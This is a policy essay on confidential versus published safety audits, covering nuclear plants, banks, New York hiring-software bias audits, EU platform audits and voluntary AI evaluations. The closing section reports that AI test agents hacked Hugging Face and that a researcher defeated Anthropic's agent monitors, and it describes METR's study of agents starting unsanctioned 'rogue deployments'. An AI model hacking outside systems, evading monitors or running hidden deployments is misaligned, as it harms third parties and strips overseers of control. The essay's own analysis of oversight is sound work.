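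The fullest chronology is in a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated Peach Bottom. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). After a review in December 1984, INPO first told the company's top two executives that performance was declining. A year later it gave Peach Bottom a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". More letters and a private meeting followed. INPO improved the grade to 4 after a review in October 1986.

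Late that year, the company assigned six engineers from General Electric to the control-room shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers, without success, and then to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that the NRC received information in March 1987 that operators had slept on duty and left the control room unattended. The NRC checked the information and shut the plant on March 31. Witnesses interviewed by the company described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

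The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the Peach Bottom shutdown, but both Stello's paper and Pate's letter attribute it to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that was already the rule in 1986, it did not work, because Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after INPO gave it a 5.

Secrecy also did little in this case to make Philadelphia Electric's managers candid. Pate described them as defensive throughout. In December 1987 the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. After Pate insisted, an INPO manager read them and found that the misconduct was more widespread than the company had admitted. The engineers who revealed the problem chose to tell a regulator that could close the plant.

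Secrecy seems to have encouraged more candor among INPO's own reviewers, though even they were careful about what they wrote down. In January 1985 an INPO representative gave the company's executives a separate note, explaining that INPO did not put subjective comments in its evaluation reports. The note described a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor performance. INPO was very unlikely to have published such a comment, since it left it out of even a confidential report.

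But the NRC managed to be blunt in its own assessment of June 1986, which criticized the company's "defensive attitude" and cited sloppy work and complacency. Public criticism from a regulator was no more effective than private criticism from INPO, and the NRC's chairman also tried a private meeting with the chief executive that November. (The NRC wasn't consistently harsh, either. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes an NRC report from the same June that found the operators well qualified, with a positive attitude toward nuclear safety.)

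In a 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that the company had punished operators but nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. John Austin, the company's president, sent it to the NRC on January 29 with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, after the letter became public, and the chief executive retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert considers the retirement a direct result of INPO's criticism.

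A public letter apparently led to both men's removal within three months, after three years of private warnings had failed to do so. Other pressures also contributed. When Pate wrote the letter, the plant had been shut for nine months and replacement electricity was costing about $5 million a month. The NRC had also rejected the company's account of the problem at a public meeting in September. Peach Bottom did not restart until April 1989, by which time a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

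### Who made nuclear plants safer

According to INPO's figures, the typical American nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91% of its maximum, and most plants had no emergency shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

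The NRC inspected the same plants throughout this period and publishes its reports, so outsiders can check its work in a way they can't check INPO's. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a paper written for a federal commission on nuclear energy, could list the NRC's more serious findings at every plant from 2000 to 2010. Stoneturn could not get a meeting with INPO in the two months it had.

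Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to either organization. Every operator has belonged to INPO since it began, and the NRC inspects every plant, so there are no plants with only one kind of review to compare. The two also rely on each other, since NRC staff check INPO's assessments for anything the NRC has missed. The Three Mile Island accident frightened the owners, who hired many managers from the Navy's nuclear program. The owners also had commercial reasons to improve, since a plant that runs at 91% of its maximum sells 44% more electricity than one that runs at 63%.

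Even two sets of reviewers did not catch every problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which confidential reviews are supposed to be good at finding.

Even some insiders have wanted INPO to be more open. In 1985 a group of industry leaders recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn, this was the only one of the group's recommendations that the industry rejected. The National Research Council, which advises the government, went further in 1992 and proposed that chronic poor performers be named publicly and face the loss of their insurance. INPO replied that its experts and plant staff needed to speak freely. In 1993 it won a nine-year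 legal battle over the issue with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

Stoneturn asks why the public can't see the reports if the NRC can. One possible reason is that the public might misread the grades, but INPO could explain them. A stronger reason is that plant staff might accept one expert reader but not thousands of inexpert ones. That may be true, but Peach Bottom is weak evidence for it, because the managers there weren't open with INPO even in private.

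### Bank ratings and bank runs

Government examiners give each American bank a rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (at significant risk of failure). The rating, called CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Neither the bank nor the government may publish it.

The fear behind this secrecy is that bad publicity can make a solvent bank insolvent, whereas it can't weaken a cableway's cables. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and has made loans worth $100 million, so it can repay everyone with $10 million to spare. But if all the depositors want their money this week, the bank must sell the loans in a hurry, perhaps for 80% of their value. It then has $90 million, and the last depositors in the queue lose $10 million. Even a depositor who knows the bank is sound should therefore join the queue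 if others are likely to.

Deposit insurance removes most of this danger for small depositors, who get their money back anyway. Larger depositors still have a reason to run.

In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed to publish its enforcement orders, which legally require banks to take steps such as raising more capital or stopping a risky kind of lending. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea. The proposal stalled until August 1989, when hundreds of failures among savings institutions led Congress to require publication.

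The 1989 law made only part of the process public. Willardson and Brunmeier (2006) explain in *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* that regulators publish the final order but not the findings that led to it. Publication also affected the wording. Regulators can often get the same result with a "cease and desist" order or a "written agreement", and banks much prefer the second because it sounds less like a punishment.

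### How publicity changed the regulators

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compared enforcement before and after the 1989 law. The earlier orders were secret, but regulators had to announce the end of any order still in force when the law took effect, and each announcement gave the order's start date. An early version of the study, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), used these announcements to identify orders from 1985 onward. It followed banks until 1997 and covered 1,105 banks that received orders.

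This method misses any order that began and ended before August 1989. Orders usually lasted two to four years, so the researchers probably found most of those from the late 1980s. Still, the missing orders exaggerate the early draft's most striking result, that regulators became five times as likely to issue an order. Banks were also in worse shape after 1989. Willardson and Brunmeier count 592 orders and other formal actions against institutions in 1992 but 81 in 1996, when the industry had recovered.

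The comparison between counties is more convincing. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that after the law, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with more newspapers per person, and did so 31% faster. A national banking crisis doesn't readily explain this difference between counties. Regulators who expected the local press to ask about their work would have had a reason to act sooner.

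Regulators also paid more attention to problems that outsiders could see. Before the law, a bank with many bad loans (75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few (25th percentile). After the law, it was 1.75 times as likely. Banks report their bad loans publicly, so a regulator who ignored them could look negligent. The risk is that examiners spend less effort on problems that only they can find, when finding those problems is the main reason to have examiners.

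The orders became 46% longer, used more boilerplate, and required another five and a half years of education to understand. This is the best evidence in either industry for the argument that publicity reduces candor. Officials knew that the public would read their orders and may have put less information in them as a result.

Depositors reacted too. In the early draft, uninsured deposits fell by about a quarter at banks with published orders, relative to similar banks without them. Insured deposits fell by 15%, although those depositors had little to lose. Local newspapers covered only about a tenth of the orders, and Kleymenova and Tomy's 2021 version of *Observing Enforcement* found that uninsured deposits fell most at banks whose orders the newspapers covered.

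Withdrawals on this scale hurt a bank but are not a run. Still, banks that received public orders after 1989 were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks that had received secret ones, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, even though their capital improved. Closing them earlier probably saved the insurance fund money if they would have failed anyway, but publication caused the failure of any that could have recovered. The study can't distinguish these cases, and regulators may also have been issuing orders to different kinds of banks after 1989.

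### What depositors did not know about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly on deposits from technology companies, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. It failed on March 10, 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve disclosed in a published review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Some of the findings concerned its exposure to rising interest rates and its plans for raising cash in an emergency, the two weaknesses that brought it down.

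The 1989 law did not help, because it applies only to formal orders. Supervisors lowered the bank's ratings in the summer of 2022 and began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that they do not have to publish. They had not finished it when the bank failed. A regulator who wants to avoid publicity, or just a dispute, can use informal measures for a long time.

Publishing the findings in 2022 might have saved the bank, because depositors could have left gradually and executives would have had a strong reason to fix the problems. But the bank's accounts already showed that its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, equal to nearly all of its capital, and few investors reacted.

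On March 8 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after that. Publishing the supervisors' 31 criticisms of the bank a few months earlier might have caused the same run. But secrecy is supposed to give a bank time to recover, and neither the bank nor its supervisors made much use of the time they had.

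Formal enforcement has since become even rarer. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026) describes a large fall in the Federal Reserve's enforcement actions in 2020 that continued under President Biden and into President Trump's second term. The 1989 law lets outsiders count the orders, but without the confidential findings they cannot tell whether banks need less correction or supervisors are doing less to correct them.

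In October 2025 the FDIC and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed to limit formal criticism mostly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Supporters want examiners to stop wasting time on paperwork. The change would also leave fewer findings on file to review after a bank fails.

### When secrecy has worked

INPO's reviews influenced plants because their recipients could put pressure on a plant's managers and stood to lose money if they didn't. The NRC could also close a plant when private pressure failed, as it did at Peach Bottom. Confidential review has a poor record when the recipients lack that power and incentive. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had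 badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them.

The reviewer also needs to want high standards. The oil spill commission contrasts INPO, which does not lobby for nuclear power, with the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO also pays its staff about as much as the industry does, so it can hire people whom plant managers will take seriously.

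Bank examiners have more legal power than INPO, and banks share the cost of each other's failures through the premiums they pay to the FDIC. But banks have no equivalent of INPO's annual meeting. Their chief executives never hear each other's ratings, so they can't press a reckless competitor to take fewer risks. Sharing the ratings safely would be hard, because banks lend to each other and place deposits with each other. If they heard that one of them had been rated a 5, they might withdraw their money and start a run.

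## Published audits of hiring software and large online platforms

Two recent laws on algorithms require companies to publish audits, whereas bank regulators don't publish examiners' findings. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. In practice, the New York law lets each employer decide whether its software is covered, so it is very hard to tell how many employers comply.

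### How a bias audit works

New York City enacted its law on automated hiring tools in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

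The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage for the most selected group. Suppose Brackfell uses software to choose which applicants to interview. The software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 27 of 100 women (27%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. If the software had selected only 21 women, the ratio would have been 0.7, which is below that threshold.

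Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. Brackfell could publish a ratio of 0.3 and go on using the software. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The law relies on other people to react. Job seekers might apply elsewhere, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission might investigate, so employers would have a reason to demand fairer software.

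Some tools score applicants instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these tools, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to Brackfell, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If Brackfell then interviews the ten highest scorers and nine are men, women are one ninth as likely as men to get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the law for relying on measures that don't reflect how employers use these tools.

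### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

An employer needs an audit only if it uses a covered tool, and outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers do, so the share that broke the law is unknown. If all 391 used one, about 5% complied with the duty to publish. If one in ten did, about 46% complied. If only the 18 that published an audit did, 100% complied.

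Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit report and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use a tool the law covers, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere obscure. When students failed to find a report, they had clicked through an average of 19 pages. The employer may also have decided not to publish an unfavorable report.

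Alternatively, the employer may have decided that its software isn't covered. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If Brackfell gives a software score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and an interview and work experience 30% each, the law applies. If it reduces the software's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, the law no longer applies, although the same software still scores the same applicants and may often decide who gets the job.

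Applicants can't see these weights. If two employers buy the same product, only one may need to have it audited. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

Firms with bad results can hide among firms that have none, a problem Dye described in 1985. New York City has no public register of bias audits, so an applicant who finds no report on an employer's website has nowhere else to check. Diners in England, by contrast, can look up a café's hygiene rating even if the café doesn't display its sticker.

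Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audits. A low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's penalty. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, of the tools fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

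The legal risk has since both fallen and risen. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to claims that a practice is discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This weakened one of the threats that Local Law 144 relied on. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognize such claims, which state courts had largely accepted already.

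### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for bias audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, only 9 of 386 ratios were that low. The two results are more compatible than they look, because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 13 different reports in the smaller collection had about 30 ratios each, for different combinations of sex and race. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, the share of reports with at least one low ratio would be

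1 − (377/386)³⁰ ≈ 0.51.

Low ratios probably cluster in certain reports, so the true share would be smaller. Still, the larger collection shows that employers publish some audits with low ratios. They may withhold the worst ones, and the published audits can't show how often that happens.

Missing information makes the published ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 20 people apply to Brackfell without stating their sex. If they are all women and the software rejects them all, it has selected 27 of 120 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75. If it selects all 20, the ratio rises to 1.31.

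Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to whichever group was being checked, which the researchers admit is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In Wright and colleagues' reports, this removed a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

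An employer's published audit may contain little or no data on its own hiring, because employers that use the same product can pool their data. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, so their audits mainly tested the generator for bias instead of the hiring software.

Old reports can also disappear. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have stopped using the software, stopped auditing it or stopped publishing the results. One employer took down its report before Wright and colleagues began their study. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers, so they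 don't know why it removed the report.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in 32 companies' published audits, in which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found only one problem.

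According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and had conducted the audits for a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

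The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would help, but many applicants don't know that software has assessed them, and those who do can't tell whether the law covers it.

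The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore checked only employers that had published audits, which gives employers another reason not to publish.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, and concluded that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did.

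The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers repeat their audits every year. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

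The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. But outsiders can't distinguish an employer that is breaking this law from one that is exempt, so one would expect a lack of evidence even if noncompliance were common. The recommendation to look beyond complaints was probably the most important, because an applicant who has never heard of an audit is unlikely to complain that one is missing.

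WilmerHale expects the department to enforce more aggressively under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who has run it for most of this year (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). The mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, which should make bias audits easier to check.

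The city has also taken a firmer public position on algorithms. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), three city agencies issued a policy statement on AI this fall, in which the department warned against using algorithms in ways that might harm consumers or workers. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. A bill announced the same month would let individuals sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices. It might give job applicants a way to challenge a missing audit, which Local Law 144 does not.

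As WilmerHale notes, the department still enforces Local Law 144. But its most prominent settlement this year, for $131.5 million with DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay. Even if the department has more staff, employers will still decide how much weight to give the software, and therefore whether it needs an audit.

Other states have not copied the requirement to publish an audit. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to notify applicants when they use hiring software, but not to audit it for bias. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the law covers software that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so it could cover tools that an employer gives less weight than an interview. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required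 them to tell employees when they use AI.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of each service that the European Commission designates as large enough for the law's strictest rules. Because the Commission makes this designation, a platform cannot escape the audits by describing its software differently. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must assess compliance with all of the platform's obligations under the law to "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute degree of confidence.

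Article 37, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), also specifies what the report must contain. The auditor must summarize the main findings, list any outside parties consulted and give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures for the platform to take and a timeframe for them.

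This is a form of tiered disclosure. Regulators receive the full report, but the platform may remove confidential passages from the public version. Pinterest, for example, published EY's 2024 audit with redactions, and *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites that version. The public can see that material was removed but can't judge how much it matters, as with a PCAOB report.

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines reports from that round, including EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's audit of TikTok. It focuses on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a version of these systems that does not rely on profiling the user. An auditor can test part of this by turning profiling off and checking what happens to the feed.

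Other obligations require much more judgment. Platforms must assess the risks their services create for society, and an auditor must decide whether the assessment was good enough. Platforms must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

An auditor's conclusion can depend on how the sample was chosen, so readers need to know this before they can interpret the opinion. Suppose one post in 10,000 on a platform is illegal. A random sample of 10,000 posts will contain one illegal post on average, but there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. Another auditor might examine 10,000 posts that users have reported and find hundreds. Both would be describing their samples accurately, but the first might conclude that the platform has almost no illegal posts and the second that it has a serious problem.

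The Commission has issued more detailed rules for these audits. In the draft discussed in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors must consider three kinds of risk. Inherent risk is the chance that a problem arises in the first place, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three. If they are 50%, 20% and 10%, the chance of an undetected problem is

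0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%.

If the platform's own checks miss 80% of problems, the auditor must reduce detection risk from 10% to 2.5% to keep the overall risk at 1%. An auditor should therefore test more at a platform with weak safeguards, although such platforms may be the least eager to pay for it.

### Which law leaves fewer gaps

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | In practice, the employer | The European Commission |
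| What does the auditor examine? | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with all of the platform's obligations under the law |
| Is there an overall verdict? | No | Yes, one of three opinions |
| Who must receive the full report? | Nobody outside the company | Regulators |
| What must follow a bad result? | Nothing | The auditor recommends measures and a timeframe |
| What does a missing report mean? | Possibly nothing | The platform has not published an audit it owes |

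The DSA leaves fewer gaps in disclosure, mainly because the Commission publishes a list of the services that must publish audit reports. Outsiders can check the list to see whether any reports are missing, although platforms can still redact parts of what they publish.

The Commission can keep such a list because very few services are large enough to be on it, and a list of frontier AI developers subject to audit would also be short. New York City has far too many employers to investigate each one's hiring process in advance. It could instead require every large employer to declare once a year whether it uses hiring software, what the software does and how much weight its output gets. The city could then check a random sample of the declarations. This would make a missing audit much more informative.

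Another approach is to regulate the companies that sell the software. Gerchick and colleagues' 44 reports involved only 22 known vendors. Vendors also control the technical details and training data that an auditor may need. Wright and colleagues note that the city can regulate local employers but not vendors based elsewhere, so regulating vendors would probably require a state or federal law. An audit of a vendor's product would also not show how each employer uses it, and the same product could produce different impact ratios at companies with different cut-off scores.

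Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the city, which would publish them all in one place and preserve the old ones. This would be cheap and would stop employers from quietly replacing an unfavorable report. But the city could not identify employers that failed to submit a required audit unless it knew which employers use the software.

New York's audits are easier to check than DSA audits. Another auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same data, while a DSA opinion may depend on whether the auditor thinks a platform has taken a risk seriously enough. The city could set a minimum ratio or require employers to explain low ones without losing this advantage. Without such a requirement, an employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 while its software continues to reject one group much more often than another.

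### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under both laws, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. New York City requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, sometimes without demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may not have published failing results.

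The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. They also had a random sample of these auditors' measurements rechecked.

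Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the usual system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully. The plants also improved their performance over time, according to Harvard Business School's summary of the experiment, so more honest auditing seems to have changed the plants' behavior too.

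The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of auditors with different reputations. But the researchers changed three things at once: how plants got their auditors, who paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed, so a regulator that adopted only one might get much less benefit.

The Gujarat method would suit New York's bias audits fairly well. The city could charge employers a fee, assign auditors from an approved list and have a second auditor recalculate some of the ratios. The Comptroller's review of the 32 published audits shows how much a second check can find. However, the Comptroller was checking the work of a city department that employers don't pay, and careless reviewers can miss problems even when they have no client to please.

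Platform audits would be harder to check this way because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a platform's risk assessment was adequate, while in Gujarat a second auditor could measure the same emissions again. Random assignment would also be difficult if few firms can audit a service as large as Facebook, and a new auditor would need time to learn how the platform works. Random checks would be the easiest part to adopt, since each platform could keep its auditor while the regulator paid another firm to repeat selected tests.

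## AI safety assessments that developers publish by choice

New York City employers and Europe's largest online platforms must by law publish audits, although an employer can often decide that its software isn't covered. Frontier AI developers have had more freedom. Some state and European laws now require them to disclose some safety information, but developers still largely decide whether outsiders assess them, what those outsiders see and how much the public learns.

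### What developers publish

Much of what the public knows about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them. A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which describes its tests and their results. Many developers also have a safety framework, which explains how they plan to manage severe risks. Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports about its models. These are self-assessments, like the Brackfell engineer's report to the board.

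Independent evaluators add to this, usually by testing a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, through the kind of API that customers use. Evaluators can learn a lot this way about what a model will do when asked, but much less about how the developer uses the model internally, which computer systems it can reach there, and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

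Developers' safety frameworks leave them plenty of discretion over outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use external evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to do so "when available and feasible". Brundage and colleagues add that contracts for outside testing are usually negotiated individually and rarely made public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

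### Three assessments on different terms

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has disclosed more about the terms of its assessments than most evaluators have. Three of its assessments from 2026 show how much those terms can vary.

In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks without a person directing each step.) A member of Anthropic's staff had started the project. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours.

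According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but current AI models would find this very hard. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the attempt almost immediately. A summary that left out either the researcher's success or the difficulty for current models would be accurate but misleading.

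Anthropic received the findings before the public did, and the published version contains redactions. Charnock and colleagues found no sign of a formal procedure for escalating a serious fault if Anthropic had declined to fix it.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, partly to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps, so they spent six days there in total.

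The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, but they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data themselves. They had too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 as the start, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from then or later.) The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes, so METR and Redwood's 91-page report does not assess whether those fixes are any good. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the wider story the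 same day. METR did not see that report beforehand, and checking it was also outside the scope.

The agreement allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which would include most of what an investigator learns on site. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

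METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then decided what non-public information about itself METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements that had required the developer's approval. METR sent each company a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing their comments.

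| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Four developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three weeks on site | Six days on site | Assessment window of four weeks |
| Access | Some of the live monitoring systems | Transcripts, agents' messages and staff | Most capable internal models, and information on how the company used and monitored them |
| What the company could redact | The published version has redactions | Anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Anything non-public about itself |
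| The company's role in the text | Received the findings first | Commented on drafts, including their tone | Saw a draft a week early, with no right to approve it |

### What evaluators leave out

METR did not charge OpenAI for the investigation, although it used free access to the company's models worth about $400,000. It does not depend on developers for income, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs them to give it access.

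METR acknowledges that this affects its work. In the four-company report, it contested redactions only for fairly strong reasons and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. During the OpenAI investigation, its staff knew they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

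Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers. If one of the four companies had much weaker safeguards than the others, a customer or regulator would want to know which one. Without that information, the weakest company benefits from the group's reputation, just as a cableway with a bad score benefits when tour operators assume it is average.

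A developer that dislikes one of METR's reports can refuse to host the next assessment. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would do little to solve this problem, since METR already takes no fee.

Both of METR's reports begin with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful, and more than the PCAOB offers when it removes a finding after a private objection. But it depends on METR's judgment of what is important, and METR admits that some interesting supporting detail was cut from the four-company report without specific notice. An insurer might want to know how often a company's monitors miss something, but couldn't tell from the statement whether the draft had included the answer.

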